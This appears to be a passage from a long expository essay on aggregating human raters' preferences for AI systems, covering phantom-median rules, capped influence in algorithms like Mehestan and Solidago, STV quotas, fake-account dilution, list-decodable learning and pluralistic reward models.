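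The result is also the highest number y such that at least a share y of the raters want y or more. In the example, 20 percent of raters want 0.2 or more, and no higher number has enough support. (A researcher's h-index has the same form, as the largest h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each.)

A short argument gives the cap. If g raters change their ballots, the median moves at most g places along the original list of points. Every stretch of length 1/n contains a phantom, so g places cover a distance of at most

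g/n

An attacker who replaces a share ε of the ballots can therefore move the result by at most ε. When 1/ε is a whole number, no rule that respects unanimity can guarantee a smaller limit, because the argument that changes one unanimous profile into another step by step applies to numerical scores as well as to lotteries.

The ordinary median belongs to the same family of rules. It places half the phantoms at 0 and half at 1, leaving a gap of length 1. When the raters are also split between 0 and 1, one ballot can move the result from 0 to 1. Spacing the phantoms evenly minimizes the largest gap.

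### What the rule guarantees to a group

Aziz and colleagues call their guarantee proportional fairness. Take any group of raters S whose positions all lie within a range of length r. The result must be no further from any member of the group than

1 − |S|/n + r

The two raters at 1 have |S|/n = 0.2 and r = 0, so the result must be within 0.8 of them, which means at least 0.2. It must also be within 0.2 of the eight raters at 0, which means at most 0.2. The only possible result is therefore 0.2.

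The proof works by counting phantoms. The result is the nth of 2n − 1 points, so n − 1 points lie on each side of it in the ordering. If the result lies outside the group's range, all |S| members are on one side of it, and at most n − |S| phantom steps separate it from the nearest member. Each step has length 1/n, so the nearest member is at most (n − |S|)/n away, and the furthest is at most r further.

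The guarantee gives little to groups in the middle of the scale. If twenty of a hundred raters are at 0.5, it requires a result within 0.8 of them, but every number from 0 to 1 is already within 0.5 of them. A group at the midpoint benefits only if it includes more than half the raters. Groups at the ends of the scale benefit most, because a result can be furthest from them.

### Exaggeration, and the only rule that satisfies both requirements

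When raters report positions on a scale, a rule is strategyproof if no rater can bring the result closer to their true position by misreporting that position. This definition assumes that raters care only about how far the result is from their position, so a rater at 0.5 likes results of 0.4 and 0.6 equally.

The uniform phantom rule is strategyproof for the same reason as the median. A rater whose position is above the result can report anything from the result upward without changing it. Reporting below the result can only lower it, moving it further from what the rater wants. In this setting, strategyproofness also means that no group can collude to misreport in a way that makes every member better off.

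Aziz and colleagues prove that the uniform phantom rule is the only strategyproof rule that satisfies proportional fairness. This holds even if the fairness guarantee covers only groups whose members share exactly the same position. They also prove that it is the only strategyproof and unanimous rule that returns the share of raters at 1 when every rater is at 0 or 1. None of the three results requires assuming anonymity, because it follows from the other conditions.

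The last step of the proof shows why the phantoms must be evenly spaced. Earlier work had shown that every strategyproof, anonymous and Pareto efficient rule on this scale is the median of the ballots and some set of n − 1 phantoms. If k raters are at 1 and the rest are at 0, any such median equals the kth phantom. Proportionality requires the result to be k/n, so the kth phantom must be at k/n.

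As with the proportional lottery, proportionality need not be assumed, because it follows from unanimity and the condition that changing a share ε of the ballots moves the result by at most ε. By the third version of the theorem, the uniform phantom rule is therefore the only strategyproof rule that meets both conditions.

Aziz and colleagues prove that when every rater reports strategically and nobody can gain by changing their report, the mean equals the uniform phantom result for the raters' true positions. The difference between the two rules matters when only some raters are strategic. Suppose five raters want 0.4 and five want 0.6. If everyone is honest, both rules return 0.5. If the second group reports 0.8 instead, the mean rises to the 0.6 they want, while the uniform phantom rule still returns 0.5.

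### What the uniform phantom rule costs

The average rater does worse under the uniform phantom rule than under the median. If a rater's satisfaction is 1 minus their distance from the result, the hundred raters in the 80/20 example have a total satisfaction of 80 under the median, the same as under majority rule, and 68 under the uniform phantom rule, the same as under the proportional lottery. In large populations, the highest achievable total is never more than about 1.207 times the total under the uniform phantom rule. The ratio reaches that maximum when about 29 percent of raters are at one end and the rest are at the other. No rule with the proportional guarantee has a better worst-case ratio, even among rules that aren't strategyproof.

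No strategyproof rule can satisfy a stronger version of proportional fairness that Aziz and colleagues consider. Proportional fairness measures distance against the whole scale from 0 to 1, even if nobody's position is above 0.5. The stronger version measures it against the range of positions that raters actually hold. With eight raters at 0 and two at 0.5, it allows only the mean, 0.1. The uniform phantom rule is the only strategyproof candidate, and it fails because it returns 0.2. When the guarantee depends on the range of the ballots, raters have a reason to widen that range.

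Results with several dimensions are a more serious problem. Suppose a developer has to set both the length and technical level of a chatbot's answers, and some raters want technical detail only if the answer is long. Aziz and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Kim Border and James Jordan that no rule is strategyproof, anonymous and respectful of unanimity if what raters want in one dimension can depend on the result in another.

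Running the uniform phantom rule separately in each dimension can also produce shares that don't add up to 1. Suppose three raters each say how often a chatbot should use styles A, B and C. The first wants A and B half the time each, the second wants A and C, and the third wants B and C. Each style then has two ballots at 0.5, one at 0, and phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3, so its median is 0.5, and the three medians add up to 1.5. Scaling them down would make each style's share depend on the ballots for the other styles, so the proof of strategyproofness would no longer apply.

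### A fixed cap for items with few raters

Under the uniform phantom rule, a rater's pull depends on how many others take part. With a thousand raters it is at most 0.001, but a single rater decides the result alone. Items with only one rater are common on review sites and in preference datasets, where each rater scores only a small fraction of the items. An attacker with 1 percent of the accounts can easily be the only rater of an obscure item, so a limit on the share of contaminated accounts doesn't protect that item.

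*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cap that does not depend on turnout. A rule has Lipschitz resilience with constant L if removing any one rater changes each item's score by at most L, whatever that rater and everyone else have submitted. Removing F attackers one at a time therefore changes a score by at most F × L, whatever share of the raters they make up.

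On an unlimited scale, the mean does not satisfy this for any L, since a single rater can move it by any amount. The median fails too, even with many raters. Suppose a thousand raters report 0, another thousand report 2L, and the rule breaks the tie by choosing the median nearest to 0. One more rater at 2L moves the median from 0 to 2L, which is twice the allowed change. On a limited scale, both rules cap each rater's pull, but the cap can be as large as the scale itself, so it offers no real protection.

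### The regularised median

The median is the number with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Allouah and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from 0. Their quadratically regularised median is the z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is the score from rater n, and the sum covers only those who scored the item. If nobody did, the result is 0.

The penalty pulls z towards 0 with a force of z/L, which grows with distance. Each rater pulls z towards their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. When no rater's score is exactly at z, these forces balance at

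z = L × (number of raters above z − number below z)

Adding one rater changes the balance by 1, so the result moves by at most L. A score of 5,000 moves it no further than any other score above z would.

Suppose 12 raters give an item +1 and 8 give it −1. The difference is 4, so the result is 4L, up to a maximum of 1. At L = 0.01 the result is 0.04, a tally of the votes scaled by L. At L = 0.25 or higher it is 1, the same as a majority vote.

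With a fixed L, adding raters has a similar effect. The table shows what happens to a 60/40 split at L = 0.01.

| Raters | At +1 / at −1 | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 / 8 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 60 / 40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 180 / 120 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 300 / 200 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.00 |

With 100 raters, L equals 1/n and the result is the same as the mean. The regularised median with L = 1/n is the uniform phantom rule, stretched to a scale from −1 to 1. Both return the point whose position on the scale equals the share of raters above it minus the share below it. A developer who fixes L in advance therefore gets a proportional result for only one number of raters. With fewer raters, the result is closer to 0, which protects obscure items. With many more, the majority decides and the forty percent lose their influence.

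The pull towards 0 can also harm small communities even when there is no attacker. Suppose only five raters can read a certain language, and all five give an answer in that language +1. At L = 0.01, its score is 0.05. An answer with 60 percent support among 300 raters has a score of 0.60, so a system that ranks answers by score will put it far ahead of the first answer, even though everyone who could read the first answer liked it.

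Even with a cap on each rater's pull, one rater can change which answer wins when scores are close. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.49, and one rater can move each score by up to L = 0.01, that rater can reverse their order.

### A mean with a cap

The mean has a stronger claim to proportionality than the regularised median, because it doesn't drift towards the majority as turnout grows. Allouah and colleagues construct a version of the mean with Lipschitz resilience. It first computes the regularised median with L/4 in place of L. It then clips every score to within nL/4 of that median, where n is the number of raters who scored the item, and averages the clipped scores.

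Removing a rater moves the centre by at most L/4 and changes the width of the interval on either side by L/4. Losing that rater's own score moves the average by at most L/2. These effects add up to at most L.

The allowed interval widens as more raters take part, so eventually it includes every honest score. If all the scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the result equals the ordinary mean once at least 8Δ/L raters have scored the item. With L = 0.1 and scores between −1 and 1, that takes 80 raters. The developer doesn't have to know Δ, which is useful when raters choose their own scales.

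But on an unlimited scale, the widening interval also helps attackers. An honest rater's pull on the mean shrinks as 1/n. An attacker's enormous score ends up at the edge of the interval, nL/4 from the centre, so after dividing by n its pull is about L/4, however many raters there are. With L = 0.01, scores between −1 and 1, and 8,000 honest raters, that is about 0.0025, ten times the most any honest rater can have. Each attacker's pull stays within the cap, but a group of attackers gets far more than its proportional share of influence. If the developer knows the true range, rejecting scores outside it removes this advantage.

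### Putting raters on a common scale

Raters use scales differently. One reviewer gives most films between 6 and 8, and another uses the whole range from 1 to 10. Stretching each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't correct for this when raters score different items. Suppose the true scores of 300 items are 1 to 300, and each rater scores items 1 and 2 and one other. After stretching, the third item always gets 1, whether its true score is 3 or 300. Allouah and colleagues prove that no method of adjusting each rater's scores separately, combined with any reasonable way of averaging, can recover the true scores in all such cases.

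Comparing raters supplies the missing information. For a rater who also scored item 3, the gap between items 1 and 2 is half the stretched range, while for one who also scored item 300 it is 1/299 of it. But attackers could then misreport such gaps to shrink another rater's scale until that rater seemed almost indifferent between all the items.

Mehestan, the algorithm that Allouah and colleagues propose, therefore applies a cap at every stage. It rescales each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1, then compares the gaps between items that pairs of raters have both scored. The capped mean combines these comparisons into a scaling factor for each rater, and a second capped mean sets how far to shift that rater's scores up or down. The regularised median then combines the adjusted scores for each item. Each capped step sets its cap at L/7. One attacker can move an adjusted score by L/7 through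 the scaling and 5L/7 through the shift, and can add L/7 in the last step, for a total of L.

If the raters all agree apart from their scales, and every two of them scored at least two common items differently, Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to a change of scale, once each item has at least

(8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

raters, where the gaps are differences between distinct true scores. For four items with true scores −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1. At L = 0.1, the formula requires 1,280 raters per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but a tighter cap raises the number in proportion. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this cost.

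### Experiments with Mehestan

The experiments used far fewer raters than the theorem requires. Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 raters and 300 items. They drew the true scores from a normal distribution and gave each honest rater a random scale and shift. Each rater scored a random selection of items. To make the missing scores less random, the researchers removed the scores that half the raters gave the best fifth of the items and the scores that the other half gave the worst fifth. They measured the correlation between each algorithm's results and the true scores over 20 repetitions.

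Without attackers, Mehestan recovered the true scores when raters scored enough items. Taking the median after stretching each rater's scores did not recover them, even with denser data, and the plain median was less accurate still. But when raters scored very few items, Mehestan was less accurate than the median of stretched scores, because too few raters had items in common. Setting the cap L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly compared with having no cap.

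In a second test, every attacker submitted the same random scores, covering all the items, while honest raters scored about 8 percent of the items. If a tenth of the accounts are attackers, they supply about 58 percent of all scores. Mehestan with L = 0.1 performed better than the uncapped version, which did poorly because the attackers could distort the scaling.

The attackers in this test were not trying to promote a particular item, and a targeted attack could do more damage. The honest raters shared the same preferences and differed only in their scales, so the experiments don't test how the algorithm treats a minority.

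Allouah and colleagues conjecture that Lipschitz resilience is incompatible with a stronger guarantee called sparse majority, which requires a rule to recover any preferences shared by a majority of sufficiently active raters, even when the rest disagree. Suppose 51 raters hold one set of preferences and 50 hold the reverse. If one rater changed sides, the rule would have to reverse the result, but the cap allows only a small change. With complete ballots, a rule can avoid this conflict by shrinking all scores almost to zero near a tie, as the regularised median does. With sparse ballots, it also has to infer each rater's scale from people who disagree with them. If the conjecture is true, a developer who wants a fixed cap on sparse data can't also guarantee that the rule will recover the majority's preferences.

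### Caps per comparison and caps per account

Preference data for language models usually consists of comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit doesn't cap how far one rater can move the scores. If 99 raters prefer A to B and one prefers B, the fitted difference in scores is ln 99, or about 4.6, and removing the one dissenter makes it infinite.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proves Lipschitz resilience for a model that learns scores from both comparisons and ratings. The model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item and assumes in advance that scores are probably close to 0. In the simplest version, with judgments between −1 and 1 and the same prior variance σ² throughout, adding or removing one judgment moves the whole list of scores a distance of at most 4σ². A smaller σ² gives a tighter cap but a poorer fit to the data.

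This cap applies to each judgment, so a rater who files 100 comparisons has a limit 100 times as high as someone who files one. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that avoids this by first fitting a separate set of scores to each rater's comparisons, then combining the raters' scores with a cap on each person's influence. The system has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos.

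Most Tournesol users compare too few videos for the original Mehestan algorithm, and comparing every pair of users takes too much computation for the site's small server. Solidago instead uses up to 100 of the most active sufficiently trusted users as a reference and adjusts everyone else's scale to theirs. This gives up some anonymity, because the result depends on whose ballots set the scale.

The main objection to a cap per rater is that it limits a group's influence only if the number of accounts is limited. With a cap of L = 0.01, an operator with 100 accounts can move a score by as much as 1, and one with 1,000 accounts can move it by as much as 10 if the scale is wide enough. The uniform phantom rule has the same weakness. If 80 honest raters are at 0 and an operator opens 20 accounts at 1, the result is 0.2, and with 80 accounts it is 0.5. Lowering L would also reduce the influence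 of a real community of the same size, so Hoang and colleagues scale each account's influence by a voting right, which depends partly on whether the account has a trusted email domain or other users vouch for it.

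## The view that the rule should return several answers

Every rule discussed so far gives all raters the same result, whether an answer, a lottery or a number, so whatever the twenty raters gain is a loss for the eighty. The conflict is milder if a developer can offer several answers. With four places to fill, the eighty can choose three answers and the twenty can choose one, so the eighty give up only their fourth choice.

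Finding one best answer also requires information that anonymous comparisons lack. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no algorithm can learn from such comparisons how the answers rank by average reward. The average depends on how strongly each rater feels, which the comparisons don't record. A rule that can return several answers doesn't have to determine which one ranks highest.

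Returning several answers doesn't guarantee proportional representation. Suppose raters can approve as many answers as they like, and the four with the most approvals win. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that if 51 percent of raters approve the same four answers and the rest approve four others, the 49 percent get none of the answers they approved. Proportional committee rules prevent this with a quota.

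### Justified representation

With n raters and k seats, a committee fails to provide justified representation if some group of at least n/k raters all approve the same answer, but none of them approves any answer on the committee. With 100 raters and four seats, such a group needs at least 25 members.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues show that a committee providing justified representation always exists and that a greedy procedure finds one. The procedure picks the answer with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the remaining raters. Suppose there are 100 raters, and after four rounds none of a group of 25 who approve the same answer has been set aside. Their answer was available in every round, so each winner must have had at least 25 approvals from the remaining raters. Four rounds would then have set aside all 100 raters, including the group, which contradicts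 the assumption.

Justified representation is a weak requirement. If one of the 25 approves an answer on the committee, the requirement is met for that group, even if the other 24 approve none. A group of 75 is guaranteed no more answers than a group of 25. A stronger version, proportional justified representation, says that if ℓ × n/k raters all approve the same ℓ answers, the committee must include at least ℓ answers that are each approved by someone in the group.

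The stronger version, proportional justified representation, makes fake accounts less useful. Suppose an operator controls 50 of 100 accounts and all of them approve answers a and b. Of the other raters, 20 approve c, 16 approve d and 14 approve e. The greedy procedure picks a, c, d and e. If the operator instead has 25 accounts approve only a and 25 approve only b, it picks a, b, c and d, which gives the operator a second seat. Under proportional justified representation, the 50 accounts would get two seats either way. Cevallos and Stewart (2020), in *A verifiably secure and proportional committee election rule*, choose it partly because it gives voters no incentive to spread their votes over several identities.

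Raters can still gain by misreporting in other ways. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021) proves that, for a fixed committee size k and enough raters n, no approval-based rule can be strategyproof, meet a mild efficiency condition, and guarantee a seat to every group of more than n/(k + 1) raters who all approve the same single answer and no other. The uniform phantom rule is both proportional and strategyproof when the output is a single number, but committee rules have no equivalent.

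### Single transferable vote

The quota n/k, known as the Hare quota, demands very little of small committees. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, note that with one seat it has no effect unless every rater approves the same answer. Most versions of single transferable vote (STV), including those used in national elections in Australia, Ireland and Malta, use the smaller Droop quota:

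⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. With 100 raters and four seats, the quota is 21. At most four separate groups can reach it, because five groups of 21 would need 105 raters. But 100 raters can form five groups of 20, and four seats aren't enough to give each group one. So 21 is the lowest quota at which a rule could guarantee a seat to every group that reaches it.

Under STV, raters rank the answers. An answer that reaches the quota of first choices wins a seat, and its votes above the quota pass to the next choices on its supporters' ballots. When no remaining answer has a quota, STV eliminates the one with the fewest votes and transfers its votes in the same way. This continues until the seats are full.

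A group can win a seat without agreeing on a favourite. Suppose 21 raters rank d and e above everything else, some putting d first and others e. If STV eliminates one of the two, its ballots from this group pass to the other, which then has at least 21 votes and wins a seat. More generally, a group that fills ℓ quotas and ranks the same ℓ or more answers above all others wins at least ℓ seats. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a guarantee of this kind, named after Michael Dummett and Henry Droop, as the test of whether a method counts as STV.

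Real communities seldom agree this completely. Suppose 63 raters rank a, b and c above everything else, except that 25 of them put the same outside answer, x, above at least one of the three. Only 38 raters still fit the definition, which is enough for one seat instead of three. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) proves that STV gives such groups a better guarantee. A group loses at most one seat for each distinct outside answer, however many members rank it too high, so the 63 raters keep two. The paper also proves that no rule could guarantee a uniformly smaller loss.

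An operator's accounts can all submit the same ranking, so the operator never has this problem. Someone who can add answers can also create the problem for a community by writing several plausible alternatives, so that different members place different ones among their favourites.

### One hundred raters and four seats

If 21 of 100 raters rank d first, d wins one of the four seats under STV, whatever the other 79 do. This holds whether the 21 are members of a religion or accounts run by one person.

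The argument about mixtures of ballots applies here too. If the 79 raters agree on four answers, those answers fill all four seats when only the 79 vote. Adding the other 21 raters changes one of those seats, so a rule with this guarantee lets 21 percent of the raters change a quarter of the result.

A group of 20 has no guarantee, because if the other 80 split evenly between four other answers, all five answers have 20 votes and a tie-break decides which one loses. A group of 19 can lose outright, for example when the other answers have 21, 20, 20 and 20 votes.

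But a group below the quota can win a seat. Suppose 20 raters back d, while the other 80 all rank a, b, c and e in that order. Answers a, b and c each take a quota of 21 votes, which leaves 17 for e. STV eliminates e, and d takes the last seat. Even 19 raters could win d the seat, because e would have only 18 votes.

A group can also influence the result when its favourite loses. A quota guarantees representation to groups that reach it, but doesn't limit the influence of smaller groups. Suppose STV is filling four seats, and a, b and c have exactly 21 first choices each, f has 14, e has 13 and d has 10. STV eliminates d. If all ten of d's supporters rank e second, e rises to 23 and wins the last seat instead of f. Ten raters, less than half a quota, have decided one of the four seats, and ten fake accounts could do the same.

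### Adding 25 fake raters

Now suppose an operator opens 25 accounts. With 125 raters, the quota rises to ⌊125/5⌋ + 1, or 26. A genuine group of 21 loses its guarantee, although none of its members has left or changed a ballot. Five extra accounts would have been enough, because the quota for 105 raters is 22.

The group can lose its seat as well as its guarantee. Suppose the genuine raters give 27 first choices to a, 26 to b, 26 to c and 21 to d. Without the operator, all four answers win. If the operator adds 25 accounts that rank a new answer, x, first, then a, b and c still win, but x leads d by 25 votes to 21. The single surplus vote from a can't close that gap, so x takes the last seat, even though the operator doesn't have a full quota either.

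The operator could instead join the majority. If the other 79 genuine raters agree on a slate of four answers and the 25 accounts copy their ballots, the slate has 104 votes, which is exactly four quotas of 26, so it wins every seat.

If the attacker replaces ballots instead of adding them, the quota stays at 21. The genuine group keeps its guarantee unless the attacker replaces one of the group's ballots.

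STV offers the most protection when attacks are large. Suppose 100 genuine raters all support the same four answers. Under plain approval voting, an operator with 101 accounts takes every seat. Under STV, the operator needs 26 accounts to be sure of one seat, 68 for two, 153 for three and 404 for all four. These are slightly more than 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the combined pool of genuine raters and operator accounts.

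But the genuine raters have to agree on something. If each names only one favourite and all the favourites differ, an operator with eight accounts can use two to back each of four answers and win all four seats.

Computer scientists study such attacks as "control by adding voters." *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2023) defines this problem as adding a limited number of votes from a pool of unregistered ones so that certain candidates are on every winning committee. An operator who can write the extra ballots has an easier task than someone who must choose from a fixed pool. Changing the voting rule may not help much. According to *Safe Voting* (2020), research on rules that cloned voters cannot affect has mainly produced impossibility results.

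Cevallos and Stewart study blockchain networks, where participants elect a committee to validate transactions. They avoid dilution by weighting each participant's vote in proportion to the money they have locked up as collateral. An attacker can open any number of accounts, but splitting the same money among them adds no weight, so the attacker's influence is limited by their budget.

One approach is designed to keep any group from getting too many seats on a committee. For every set of committee members, it adds up the votes of everyone who backs at least one of them and divides by the number of members in the set. The lowest result shows where the committee is easiest to capture, so the approach favors the committee whose lowest result is highest.

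In a small example, a minority needs almost the same share of the vote to win a seat under this measure as under STV. Suppose a committee has four seats, 79 units of voting weight support a, b, c and e, and 21 support d. If d joins a, b and c, the seat with the least support is d's, with 21. If e joins them instead, the 79 units are spread over four seats, or 19.75 each, so the measure favors d. With 81 and 19 units, the figures are 19 with d and 20.25 with e, so it favors e. A rule designed only to stop attackers would therefore give a seat to a minority of 21 percent. Cevallos and Stewart prove that an efficient rule can satisfy proportional justified representation and also come within a factor of 3.15 of the best possible value of their measure.

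### When most of the data may be bad

Statisticians reached a similar idea while working on the problem of bad data. The usual guarantees of robust statistics no longer hold once half the data may be arbitrary. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study what is still possible when only a share α of the data is good, even if α is well below one half. Their algorithm returns a short list of estimates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate, an approach called list-decodable learning.

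Suppose 100 raters say how long a chatbot's answers should be. Thirty want about 50 words, 25 want about 200, 25 want about 500 and 20 want about 1,000. If the only assumption is that at least 20 percent of the raters are genuine, any of the four groups could be the genuine one. A single number can be close to only one group's preferred length, so a list must include a number near each of the four to be sure of containing an accurate one.

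*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) uses this argument to explain why asking for a single estimate makes no sense when α is one half or less. The list must include an entry for every coherent group of share α, because the guarantee would fail if an omitted group were the genuine one. An operator with 20 similar accounts gets an entry for the same reason.

The list can stay short because bad data that resembles the good data can't move the estimate far, and bad data that is very different forms its own cluster, which the algorithm can separate. Charikar and colleagues also consider data with several genuine groups, each with at least a share α of the points and a limited spread. They prove that the algorithm assigns nearly all of a group's points to list entries close to that group's average, even when the remaining data is arbitrary.

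How close depends on the size of the group. If σ is the group's spread, the error is at most a constant times

σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

so smaller groups get less accurate entries. The 2020 paper removes the logarithm and gives a much faster algorithm. Even then, the bound is about three times as large for a group of 2 percent as for a group of 20 percent with the same spread.

### Lists and committees

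The list of Charikar and colleagues has at most

⌊1 / ((1 − s)α)⌋

entries, where s is a slack parameter between 0 and one half. At α = 0.21 and s = 0.04, that is four entries. A four-seat committee also guarantees a seat to 21 percent of raters.

The match arises because at most 1/α separate groups can each have a share α of the data, so ⌊1/α⌋ places are enough for all of them. At least in a large electorate, that is also the size of the smallest committee for which every group of that share meets the Droop quota. As s approaches zero, the list's length approaches the same number, although the permitted error grows as 1/√s.

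Fake raters affect the list and the committee in the same way. After the operator adds 25 accounts, the genuine group of 21 is only 16.8 percent of the pool, so the list needs five entries to include it. A fifth committee seat would also restore the group's guarantee, because the quota for 125 raters and five seats is 21. But if the operator adds 1,000 accounts, the list and the committee each need 52 places. The fake accounts could fill 47 of them, and the community's answer would be hard to find among the rest.

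This parallel is only a comparison, and researchers in the two fields do not seem to have drawn it. A list is certain to contain an accurate entry only if the good data satisfies statistical assumptions, such as a limited spread. If 21 raters want answers ranging from 50 to 5,000 words, their average may represent none of them well. STV makes no assumption about how opinions are distributed, but it needs the members of a group to rank some of the same answers above the rest.

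A list also doesn't guarantee fairness. 63 raters who agree on three answers get three seats on a four-seat committee, but they may get only one entry on a list, the same as a group of 21. Lists and committees also have different purposes. The entries on a list are rival guesses about which data is good, and all but one may be worthless, while the members of a committee can all be legitimate answers that different people want.

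### Who chooses from the list

One objection is that a list only postpones the decision. If the developer has to pick one entry for everybody, the conflict between the eighty and the twenty returns. Asking the same raters to vote on the entries would let the majority, or the operator with the most accounts, choose. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a small amount of verified data to pick the right entry, but this requires information that the anonymous ballots do not contain.

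Many features of a chatbot can vary between users, so nobody has to choose them for everyone. For example, one person can get long answers and another short ones. Several recent methods train more than one reward model or language model for this purpose.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a weighted set of reward functions from pooled comparisons, without knowing which rater made which comparison. For every pair of answers, they aim for the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher to equal the share of raters who prefer it. For the 80/20 question, five equally weighted functions achieve this if four score A higher and one scores B higher.

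They prove that the number of functions needn't grow with the number of raters. On the order of 1/e functions are enough to keep the average squared difference between the weights and the true shares down to e. This is because drawing m raters at random and using their true reward functions gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/m on a question that splits the raters p to 1 − p. That is at most 1/(4m), so 25 functions bring it down to 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. An error that large could easily hide a group of 5 percent.

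The functions also need not match any real community. Populations with very different favourites can produce the same pooled comparisons, so a set of reward functions that fits one population fits the others equally well. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to recover the raters' actual preferences from this kind of data.

They also show how to remove extreme reward functions, which can remove a minority's function. They score each function by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen rater on a randomly chosen pair. When the set matches the raters' shares exactly, a function counts as an outlier if its score is more than β times the lowest achievable, where β is a number the developer chooses. If the same twenty raters oppose the same eighty on every question, the minority's function disagrees with a random rater 80 percent of the time and the majority's 20 percent.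 The minority's score is four times as high, so any β below 4 removes its function. For a minority of 10 percent, any β below 9 does. After the twenty raters' function is removed, the average squared error is only 0.04, so a developer who looked only at this average might not notice that a fifth of the raters were no longer represented.

### Using several answers at once

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to use such a set. The system can show answers from several models side by side, let users pick the model that suits them, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Drawing at random again gives everyone the same lottery, which is the proportional lottery when there are two answers and the match to the raters' shares is exact.

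Showing answers side by side requires deciding how much space each should get. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) considers a slate with one statement in favour of an opinion and one against it. Both groups are represented, but the slate is misleading if far more people hold one opinion than the other. The paper proposes a balanced version of justified representation, under which each opinion's share of the space reflects the share of people who hold it. An operator of fake accounts could then gain space only in proportion to the number of accounts.

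Letting users choose can remove the competition for places. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed set of reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, which users weight differently. The algorithm builds a portfolio of models that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting, and a provider can offer the portfolio as a menu of presets.

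No quota is involved, because the portfolio covers a weighting whether a million people hold it or only one. For a given set of reward functions, a thousand fake accounts can't push a genuine user's option off the menu. This is a stronger protection against dilution than any committee rule offers. The cost is a menu that may have to be long. With d reward functions, the proven limit on its size is

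d × (2 + (6/μ) × log(1/a))^(d − 1)

where smaller values of μ and a mean a closer approximation. With two reward functions, μ = 0.1 and a = 0.01, the limit is about 557 models. This is a worst case, and the algorithm also prunes models that it doesn't need.

The protection covers only the trade-offs that the developer included. If a community's main concern is blasphemy and none of the reward functions measures it, no weighting of them will address it. If the reward functions come from human ratings, an attacker can also target those ratings.

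Other methods learn from users which options to offer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into clusters, trains a reward model for each cluster, and uses that model to train a robot policy. With a fixed number of clusters, fake users can compete with real ones for a policy, much as they compete for committee seats. Each cluster's model also learns a little from the other clusters' data, which makes the small clusters' models more stable but probably pulls them somewhat towards the majority.

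*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a more personal method, low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small number of basic reward functions from everyone's data and combines them differently for each user. A fake account's combination affects nobody else, but many fake accounts could still distort the shared functions.

Personal options can also harm society. Halpern and colleagues keep their set of models small, partly because they worry that extreme personalisation would reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. User choice also cannot settle questions where one person's answer affects others. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a poison only to users who select that option does not protect those users' potential victims.

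Even a harmless menu needs a default. If 90 percent of users never open the settings, the developer who picks the default decides what most users get.

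## Whether a minority can be told apart from attackers, and with what information

Much of the disagreement between these views comes from different guesses about the twenty raters. Someone who thinks they are fake or mistaken will want the majority's answer, and someone who thinks they are a real community will want them to have a share of the lottery or a committee seat. The ballots on a single question can't show which guess is right, because both fit the same 80/20 profile. But raters usually answer many questions, and developers often look for attackers in the pattern of answers.

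### What the ballots can show

One test is whether a rater is consistent. A rater who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, or who changes their answer when a question is repeated, may be clicking at random. This test catches careless raters, but an attacker can pass it with a script that submits the same ranking every time. It can also flag honest people, who contradict themselves on close questions. Someone who picks one option only 60 percent of the time will give different answers to a repeated question 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone who tosses a coin.

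Developers can also check how well a rater's answers fit a statistical model. Many such models assume that each question has one true answer. In MACE, a common one, a rater is assumed either to give the true answer or to "spam", which means answering without regard to it, and the model estimates how often each rater spams. Suppose a community disagrees with the majority on a share d of yes-or-no questions, and the model treats the majority's answers as true. A careful member of the community then matches the majority on a share 1 − d of the questions. A rater who answers at random a share s of the time, and otherwise gives the majority's answer, matches it on a share 1 − s/2. These shares are equal when s = 2d, so the careful member seems to spam 40 percent of the time at d = 0.2, and all the time at d = 0.5.

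*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) includes a simulation of this problem with 150 raters, split about 80/20 into two groups, and 500 items with two possible labels. Five raters labelled each item, and each rater had their own rate of random answering. On some items the two groups held opposite opinions. As the share of such items rose, majority vote and four statistical models, including MACE, became less accurate about the minority's labels but stayed accurate about the majority's. MACE's estimates of the raters' competence had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the true values. Ivey and colleagues warn that a developer could easily conclude that the raters were bad when they merely disagreed.

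Few studies seem to record which real raters a filter removes and which groups they belong to. This simulation comes close, but it measures lost labels instead of removed people, and its spammers answer at random instead of copying one another.

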